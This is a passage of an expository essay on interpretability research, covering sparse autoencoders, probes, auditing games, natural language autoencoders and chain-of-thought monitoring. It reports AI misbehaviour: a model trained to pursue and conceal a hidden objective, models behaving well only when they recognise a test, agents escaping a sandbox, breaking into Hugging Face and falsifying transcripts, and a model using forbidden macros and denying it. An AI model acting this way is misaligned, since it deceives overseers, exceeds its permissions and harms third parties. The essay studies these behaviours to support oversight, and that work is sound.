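Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model then predicted text. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

Greenblatt, whom the OpenAI team thanked for discussions, had used the same scale to set a standard for explanations. People should be able to use them to build a system as good as one trained with 90% of the original computation. The two figures are not quite comparable, and the differences mostly make OpenAI's result look worse. Greenblatt's 90% concerned what people could explain, while OpenAI's 10% is what the features preserved, whether or not anyone understood them, and explaining the features could only lose more. The autoencoder also replaced the activations at only one layer, and errors would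 presumably build up if researchers replaced them throughout the model.

The same dictionary looked excellent on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, and had called an overestimate, with 98.2% of the loss recovered. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss with the activations set to zero is 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves the loss 0.18 too high, or 9% above normal. Under the rough power law used earlier for Greenblatt's standard, a model with a 9% higher loss was trained with less than a fifth of the computation.

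Half a year before OpenAI's result, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how much of this gap matters in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured against simple word statistics, would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessor might therefore lie entirely in the unexplained part. (The 98.2% above uses a much weaker baseline and would not meet this test.) Nanda was not convinced that every use of interpretability needed 99%. He suggested that models might consist largely of dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, and that swapping in a replacement can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to a missing idea. But he was pessimistic about listing all features to rule out a deceptive one, which he thought would need something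 like 99.9%.

The missing part would matter less if it were random noise, and some of it may be. Gao and colleagues found that their curves fitted much better with a constant term, which represents error that no dictionary of any size would remove. They suggested that this error might come from unstructured noise in the activations or from structure of a different kind. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark supported the second explanation later in 2024, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a simple linear map from the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same passages of text as smaller ones. If the errors came only from rare concepts that a larger dictionary would capture, they should have been harder to predict and more scattered. An auditor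 with a list of features would therefore have to allow for systematic structure missing from the list.

### Features that combine and features that hide

In the one-layer model, a feature for base64 text had split into three as the dictionary grew. Features split in Claude too, where a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

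Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a test to separate these two cases. They added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary was now representing the same thing twice. Using GPT-2 and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, they found many features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse.

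That alone would be a reason to build larger dictionaries. But some of their features each resembled several features in a smaller dictionary, which suggested that the larger one had combined them. Bricken and colleagues had warned that the penalty on activity encourages such compounds. For example, a dictionary with room for nine features may replace three colours and three shapes with their nine combinations, which add no information.

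Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, Germany and famous people. These parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries. As dictionaries grow, then, they become more complete but their features become less elementary, and no size gives a complete list of elementary features. The researchers advised people to try several sizes and use the one that suited the task. They did not know whether a model has a single correct set of features.

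Compounds lengthen the list of features, but they do appear on it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault that is harder to notice. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one feature seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". The dictionary had a separate feature for "short", which had taken over recording the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

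The penalty on activity explains it. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" as perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1. On "sand" the activation vector is p, and on "short" it is p + c. A dictionary with one entry for p and one for c needs a total activity of 2 to rebuild "short". Now replace the second entry with (p + c)/√2. It can rebuild "short" alone with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, as long as the first entry stays off. The encoder can arrange this easily, because reading the first feature along p − c gives

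p · (p − c) = 1 for "sand", and (p + c) · (p − c) = 0 for "short".

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has the lower loss because "short" never occurs without its first letter, so the dictionary never has to represent c by itself. The same change lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder found all four. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, appear only alongside another that was active on 25%. The entry for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it appeared to cover.

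In "A is for Absorption", switching off Gemma's "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the "starts with S" component was removed from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had almost no effect, so the damage had come from the absorbed component. The paper reports absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries tested, and changing their size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

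Absorption undermines the most natural way to use a dictionary in a safety audit, which is to check whether a relevant feature is active. Suppose a dictionary has a feature that responds to deception in every example an inspector tries. The model may also have a more specific feature for one type of deception, perhaps one it uses in a particular kind of negotiation, and the general feature may be inactive in those cases. Its inactivity would then be poor evidence that the model was being honest.

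### Different dictionaries from the same model

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which should not matter much if a model has one true set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to get the closest overall match, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

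Dictionaries from different runs shared 42% of their features on a small Pythia model, with 32,768 features per dictionary, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. The share of features unique to one dictionary fell only slowly as more runs were added. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had still not appeared in any of the other eight. Many of these had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses many features that another run would have found.

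The overlap between dictionaries increased with more training and decreased with dictionary size. It also depended on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty on activity, had found more than 90% of features in common. OpenAI had replaced that penalty with a newer method that keeps the k most active features, and this method gave less consistent dictionaries. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had compared dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer models and taken the similarity of their features as a sign that the features were real. That evidence now looks weaker for large dictionaries.

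Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of dictionary learning in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Most features appeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none, and the average chance of reappearing was about 75%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the unstable ones being active less often.

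The unstable features were not random either. Taken together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, and only the individual directions changed. It is easy to see how this could happen. Three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space span the whole space, and so do the directions

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3,

which are also perpendicular to one another. No direction in the second set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find nothing in common between two dictionaries that describe the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between runs is of this kind. The dictionaries agree on where something is represented and disagree on how to divide it up.

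They also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After some further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones and contained far fewer unstable features. This is useful for dependably describing what the model usually does, but it helps less with compiling a complete list of features. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, less than half as often as the stable ones, and a list must include rare features to reveal behaviour that testing misses. A feature with a small effect on the average loss may still matter when it is active. The study also used a small model, with 16,384 features per dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose had found the worst disagreement in their largest model.

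### Structure in the data or in the model

Even if training produced the same dictionary every time, that dictionary might describe the text better than it described the model. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made this argument in a comment on the 2023 dialogue. A hypothetical network draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail, and its second half draws whatever the numbers specify. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might well find features for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might add a feature for fat giraffes, because each of these is rare and easy to separate from the rest. But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Someone could make it draw a unicorn by setting the fifty numbers by hand, even if it had never drawn one.

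Steering experiments do not settle whether dictionary learning finds the units a model computes with. Suppose a network represents animals by their furriness, size and other traits. Pushing its activations along a "giraffe" direction would set those traits to a giraffe's values, and the network would draw a giraffe, even if it never used "giraffe" as a unit. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that Claude responds as expected when steered along the bridge direction, but the model could still compute in smaller or different units.

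A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model, unlike the drawing network, does an enormous number of different things but usually only a few at once. A dictionary of limited size has no room for a thousand animal entries when it also needs entries for Latin grammar and program code, so it may do better to keep the fifty general ones. This is a good reply for a small dictionary, but it weakens as the dictionary grows and has room for the thousand. The compounds that Leask and colleagues later found in larger dictionaries are what one would expect from Bushnaq's argument.

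One way to test the worry is to train an autoencoder on an untrained network. Sam Marks and two collaborators had tried this on a Pythia model with random weights and reported, in the same discussion, that the features looked bad. The best ones responded to a single word such as "man", and most were active on more than a tenth of all tokens with no visible pattern. The 2025 study that found similar automated scores for random and trained models was later given a more cautious title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The two results are compatible because a person who reads through the features can see a difference that the scores researchers use on millions of features often do not reflect.

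Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the scores more directly by preventing autoencoders from learning properly. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let each direction move only as long as it kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the restricted versions did nearly as well as the ordinary ones:

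| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restrictions are looser than they seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component, and with more than 70,000 directions, some will start close to any feature worth finding. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary dictionaries are arbitrary, but it does show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. These tests were the main evidence for most of those features.

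Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave the features very different frequencies, as in real text. Each autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps the k most active features on each input, recovered 43%. All four found the common features and missed the rare ones. When every feature was equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered three of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

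This test may be harder than recovering features from a real model. The compressed-sensing bound described earlier depends on k log(n/k), which is about 100 here, the same as the number of dimensions. For one of the team's Gemma dictionaries, with 160 of 73,728 features active, it is about 980 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, which is much less crowded if the dictionary has roughly the right size. The result is still important because it shows that reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee recovering the features. Gao and colleagues had noticed an extreme case, in which an autoencoder with unlimited features, one active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by giving every possible activation its own entry.

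They had also tried to measure how much of GPT-2 people could explain. They described its features with simple word patterns, used these patterns to predict the features' activity, and ran the model on the predictions. This preserved more of the model's performance than a table of which word tends to follow which. That is an achievement for an automatic method, but a modest one for a model from 2019.

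### From features to circuits

A list of features does not show how the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues had also suspected that many features were spread across several layers, and an autoencoder trained on a single layer could not reassemble these. In March 2025 Anthropic addressed both problems in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The new tool was a variant of the autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place, and the weights between its features show how one feature affects another. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that the features of transcoders were also easier to interpret. Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from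 one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If fᵏ lists the features that read from layer k, the predicted output of layer l is

ŷˡ = D¹ˡf¹ + D²ˡf² + … + Dˡˡfˡ,

where each D is a grid of learned weights. A computation that the original model repeats or spreads across ten layers can then appear as one feature.

For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the active features and the connections between them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, and these, together with features for capitals, leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Casper had complained in 2023 that researchers could explain only algorithms they had guessed in advance. The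 algorithm in the Dallas example was easy to guess, but others were not. When writing rhymes, for instance, the model often chose the rhyming word before it began the line.

Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even the successful graphs covered only part of the computation. They did not explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens, and they included "error nodes" that made up for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Without these corrections, a model running on transcoder features predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Each graph can also show only how a model did something on one prompt, whereas the 2022 plan was to show that a model would never do something on any prompt.

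Transcoders also share the faults of dictionary learning, since training still rewards them for using few features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other organisations, says the method's limits include high reconstruction errors, cost, and the assumption that features are directions. It also raises the more basic objection that dictionary learning divides up a model's activations, when the mechanisms to be explained are in its weights.

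Several of the same people were already working on an alternative. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues treated all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looked for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training pushes the components toward three conditions: they sum to the original weights, the network needs only a few of them on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. Because the components are pieces of the network itself, a pattern that exists only in the text can't be one of them. In Bushnaq's drawing network, the method should find the part that turns a number for furriness into fur, and it should not find a part for giraffes.

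The method recovered the expected components in toy networks, including the toy model of superposition. But it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. One of its test cases was also the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, whose apparent computation in superposition later turned out to depend on an accident in the design. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor published that June, needed less compute and was more stable. These methods avoid some objections to dictionary learning by changing what researchers decompose. They still rely on a preference for few and simple parts, and nobody has shown that a large language model's mechanisms have that form.

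### Engineering or science

A fair test of Anthropic's forecast is which problems shrink when researchers apply the same method with more computing power and better code. Dead features quickly became less of a problem. Rare concepts also become less of a problem, but the computing power required rises so steeply that Templeton and colleagues did not expect anyone to use that much. On these points the forecast was right, and people who had doubted that the method would work on a commercial model at all were wrong.

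Better training and larger dictionaries do not fix the other faults. Absorption lowers the training loss, so training an autoencoder better does not prevent it. Larger dictionaries contain more compounds and agree less with one another. To fix these problems, researchers have to change the training objective, and to do that they need to know what a feature is, or at least have a test that tells a good dictionary from a bad one. Anthropic's team said in 2023 that it lacked such a test, and repeated the point after scaling up. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they could study very precisely how to reduce the loss, but that it was unclear whether the loss measured what they cared about. Eight months after the announcement that the next obstacle was engineering, they described some of their remaining problems as "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research".

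The main remaining problems were therefore scientific, and most remain. Researchers in 2026 can describe more exactly how dictionaries fail and can make them more consistent, but the scores they use to compare dictionaries do not reliably distinguish a trained one from a partly random one. In the abstract of Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, reissued that year, Templeton and colleagues stated that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether the features captured what the model computes.

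## Does knowing a model's features help to make it safe?

An incomplete dictionary can still contain the features that matter for a particular job. Some researchers therefore began to judge dictionaries by what people could do with them, as Rohin Shah had recommended in 2023. A fair test compares the features with a baseline, a simpler method that might do the same job.

Casper had also wanted tools that engineers could use. But when Anthropic published its features for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, part of his response was about what people outside the field would conclude. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told governments that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem in AI, and Casper thought that broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to such misconceptions. Readers replied that this was unfair to Anthropic, which had admitted in its paper that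 its methods might not measure what mattered. Olah had also told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained. One reader thought Andreessen Horowitz was simply lying. Casper called the replies basically fair, but still thought it reasonable to ask researchers to write with such misuse in mind. The exchange did not settle whether the features were useful, and the best-known comparisons with other methods came the following year.

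### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah and Nanda, reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help to detect harmful requests. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with something as ambitious as detecting deceptive alignment, they should already make something new possible.

People who want a model's help with something harmful often add a jailbreak, text designed to get round the model's refusal. The detectors had to recognise harmful intent whether or not the jailbreak worked, without flagging harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. The test prompts used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look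 dangerous that were not in the training data.

The baseline was a linear probe on the activations h of Google's Gemma 2 9B. It scored each prompt as w·h + b, with the weights w and the constant b fitted to the labelled examples. The other detector used a weighted sum of only a few features from a dictionary.

The team expected the second detector to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it used only a handful of meaningful features and so should have to rely on the concept itself. A probe with a weight for every coordinate can instead fit accidental patterns in its training data.

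The opposite happened. The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the unfamiliar set, it scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature could properly separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

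Part of the reason was that the dictionary had lost information. An activation vector h is the sum of the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ and an error e, so a probe's score is w·ĥ + w·e + b, and working from the features alone drops the w·e term. When Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes to ĥ instead of h, performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

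The team could not say why the features did so poorly. The dictionary may have missed the relevant ones, which is plausible because most of the designs Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not provide a short description of it. This would support Segerie's suspicion that dangerous properties do not show up as items on a list.

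The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was one for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data before making the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so their results may slightly understate the value of features.

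### Other comparisons with simpler methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built from features with ordinary probes on a wide range of datasets, looking for difficult conditions in which features might have an advantage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also took part, so the study is not fully independent of DeepMind's. According to Smith and colleagues, the probes built from features did better only rarely, when many of the training labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' own post about the study, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones.

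In the same post, the researchers say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished when they compared against a stronger baseline. For example, using each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt can beat a linear probe that reads only one token, but it did not consistently beat a probe with a small attention mechanism, which also reads the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as well as a well-known dataset's own labels, which showed how many of those labels were wrong. But they could get similar results without a dictionary, for instance by looking at the passages of ordinary text on which a linear probe scored highest.

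*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions three earlier successes, all from 2024, in which researchers used features to remove bias from a classifier, to find faults in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each study examined one example in detail, and the studies varied in how rigorously they compared features with other methods. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later found that features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology, but Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour.

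Dictionaries did no better at steering a model's behaviour, which Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Smith and colleagues cited further negative results for dictionaries from AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and from a study in which Farrell and colleagues tried to use features to make a model unlearn something. They thought no single failure was decisive, but they would have expected good applications to be easier to find if dictionaries were a large advance in interpretability. As a result, the DeepMind team gave dictionary research a lower priority.

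Dictionaries could still be useful despite these comparisons. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect harmful intent before training a probe to detect it. Researchers can train a dictionary without suspecting anything in particular, as the feature for question marks showed on a small scale, and Smith and colleagues still thought dictionaries were promising for exploring failures that nobody could explain. However, researchers have seldom needed features to detect or change something they could already specify.

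### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic tried a task closer to the advocates' original purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, then asked auditors who did not know the objective to find it. OpenAI's team had played a similar auditing game with image classifiers in 2019, but this model was much more capable, and the auditors were looking for an objective rather than a mistake.

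*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's team made the model. The team first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and a more harmful one was giving lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor had to discover the single motive behind dozens of odd habits, which was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

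Interpretability tools helped some auditors to win, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools worked by helping them trace the strange behaviour back to the training data. In a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, an AI agent acting as the auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, including the documents about the invented study. It failed when the autoencoder's training text omitted those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the autoencoder might be little more than an elaborate way of searching for incriminating text.

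If so, an ordinary search might do as well. In their own version of the test, agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An auditor who knew where to search therefore did not need the features. The features were also not enough when the dictionary had not been trained on the relevant documents. Segerie had predicted something like this second problem when he argued that dictionary learning would miss a hidden behaviour whose trigger never appeared in the sample.

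Developers have their own training data, so a tool that helps them search it can be useful. But a real model might acquire a bad motive even if no document in that data describes it.

### Features in reports on new models

Anthropic also uses features in its system cards, the reports on testing that it publishes with new models. The best-known example is the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which devotes more than 20 pages to what the company found inside the model. Much of this is about the risk that a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test, which often puts it in an invented situation, such as one where it could blackmail somebody.

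*Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that features related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", became more active during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

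This is among the best evidence that features can be useful for safety. The experiment changed what people could conclude from the ordinary tests, since some of the good behaviour had depended on the model's recognising them. But researchers can make the same kind of change without a dictionary. When Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 4.6, it ran the model on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matching prompt that did not, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

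v = h(test) − h(control).

Researchers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a multiple of a vector from its activations. They can compute this vector from a pair of prompts, without having found the right features. A dictionary of features may still help them notice that something has changed during training, before they know which prompts to write.

In 2026, Anthropic also used features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a set of outside notes on the model's system card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the notes adds that an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged some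 of them using features associated with deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Linear probes could do similar work for any concept with enough labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder provides many candidate features at once.

Anthropic reported further findings from inside its models in two system cards from June 2026. It wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were wrong. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Such findings help people interpret behaviour they have already observed, which interpretability could not do for a commercial model in 2023.

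In August 2025, shortly before Sonnet 4.5 appeared, Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher who works on interpretability and supports it, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field still had no success story for safety. Potts gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, investigated it informally, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to find a circuit. If their own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would invest first in a large amount of adversarial testing, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when such tests began to fail.

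### Explanations in ordinary language

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a tool that does without a list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, each a modified copy of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short description z in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector:

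h → z → ĥ.

Training rewards the pair for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers measured success by the share of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E means the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always gave h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the team first trained them on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

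NLAs do not depend on solving superposition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says they replace the dictionary with "ordinary English". Nobody has to find the feature directions or decide how many there are, and the method does not assume that only a few features are active at once. It does not even assume that features are directions, so it might describe the circle of weekdays as easily as a single concept. The model's activations may still hold just as many features in superposition, and the verbalizer has to learn to read them, much as the model's own later layers do.

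Earlier tools such as *LatentQA* had also used language models to answer questions about activations, but researchers had to train them on examples with known answers. An NLA needs no such answers, and researchers don't have to know what to ask. During testing, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language being Russian well before it began to reply. This led researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

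Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the hidden-objective test. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools found it in less than 3%. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

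The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had already found a representation of reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs at a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The team had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favours tools that provide such evidence. And an auditor who ran the agent many times to make up for the low success rate would still have to recognise which report was correct.

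The greater problem is that the descriptions may be false. NLAs often invent details, such as quotations that never appeared in the text. People can check those against the text, but they cannot check a claim about what the model was "thinking" in the same way. They also cannot tell which part of an activation produced a given claim. Olah had warned in 2023 that an AI's audit is only as trustworthy as the AI itself, and here the auditor is a copy of the model it audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hoped that training would make a verbalizer's reports honest even if the original model's would not be, because the verbalizer is rewarded for reproducing the activation.

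*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to regenerate the activation, not that the description is accurate. A verbalizer could achieve this by copying the text the model had just read, which would reveal nothing about how the model interpreted it. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that as training continued, the reconstructions improved but the descriptions lost some useful information. For example, they became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem.

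Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions of Qwen's activations could reveal things Qwen failed to report. Qwen was better at guessing a writer's native language or the period of a book from these descriptions than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the text. For an auditor with access to a stronger model, having that model read the text is another baseline these tools have to beat.

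Anthropic's researchers therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and check them in other ways. In one test of Opus 4.6, a calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions, which do not depend on dictionary learning, suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. A graph of its features, found by dictionary learning, confirmed this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool replied.

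### Reading a model's written reasoning

In 2023 Segerie had preferred a much simpler way to look for deception, by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. By 2025 many others saw its value too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it "a unique opportunity" for safety, because people or other AI systems can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and that developers could lose it through how they trained their models.

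Monitoring a model's chain of thought works best if the model needs to write down its reasoning on hard problems and can't easily control what the text reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported good news about control. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* was less hopeful. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can also give them more control over what they write. Although their measures were imperfect, the researchers concluded that models would become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

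The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Its May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, set out how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. AISI then tested unreleased models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of these properties were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

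People still turn to written reasoning when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts. The blogger James Henry found no mention of interpretability in either METR's or OpenAI's report on the incident (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).

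The incident partly supports Segerie's preference. OpenAI said its system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for that test. However, METR also found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected someone to score them. About 7% of the transcripts it checked contained small falsifications, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

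Tools that read activations might help when a model's written output omits or misstates what it is doing. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions forbade macros (shortcuts that generate code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. So far, however, these tools require too much computation to replace the monitoring of written reasoning. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

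### From particular findings to all of a model's behaviour

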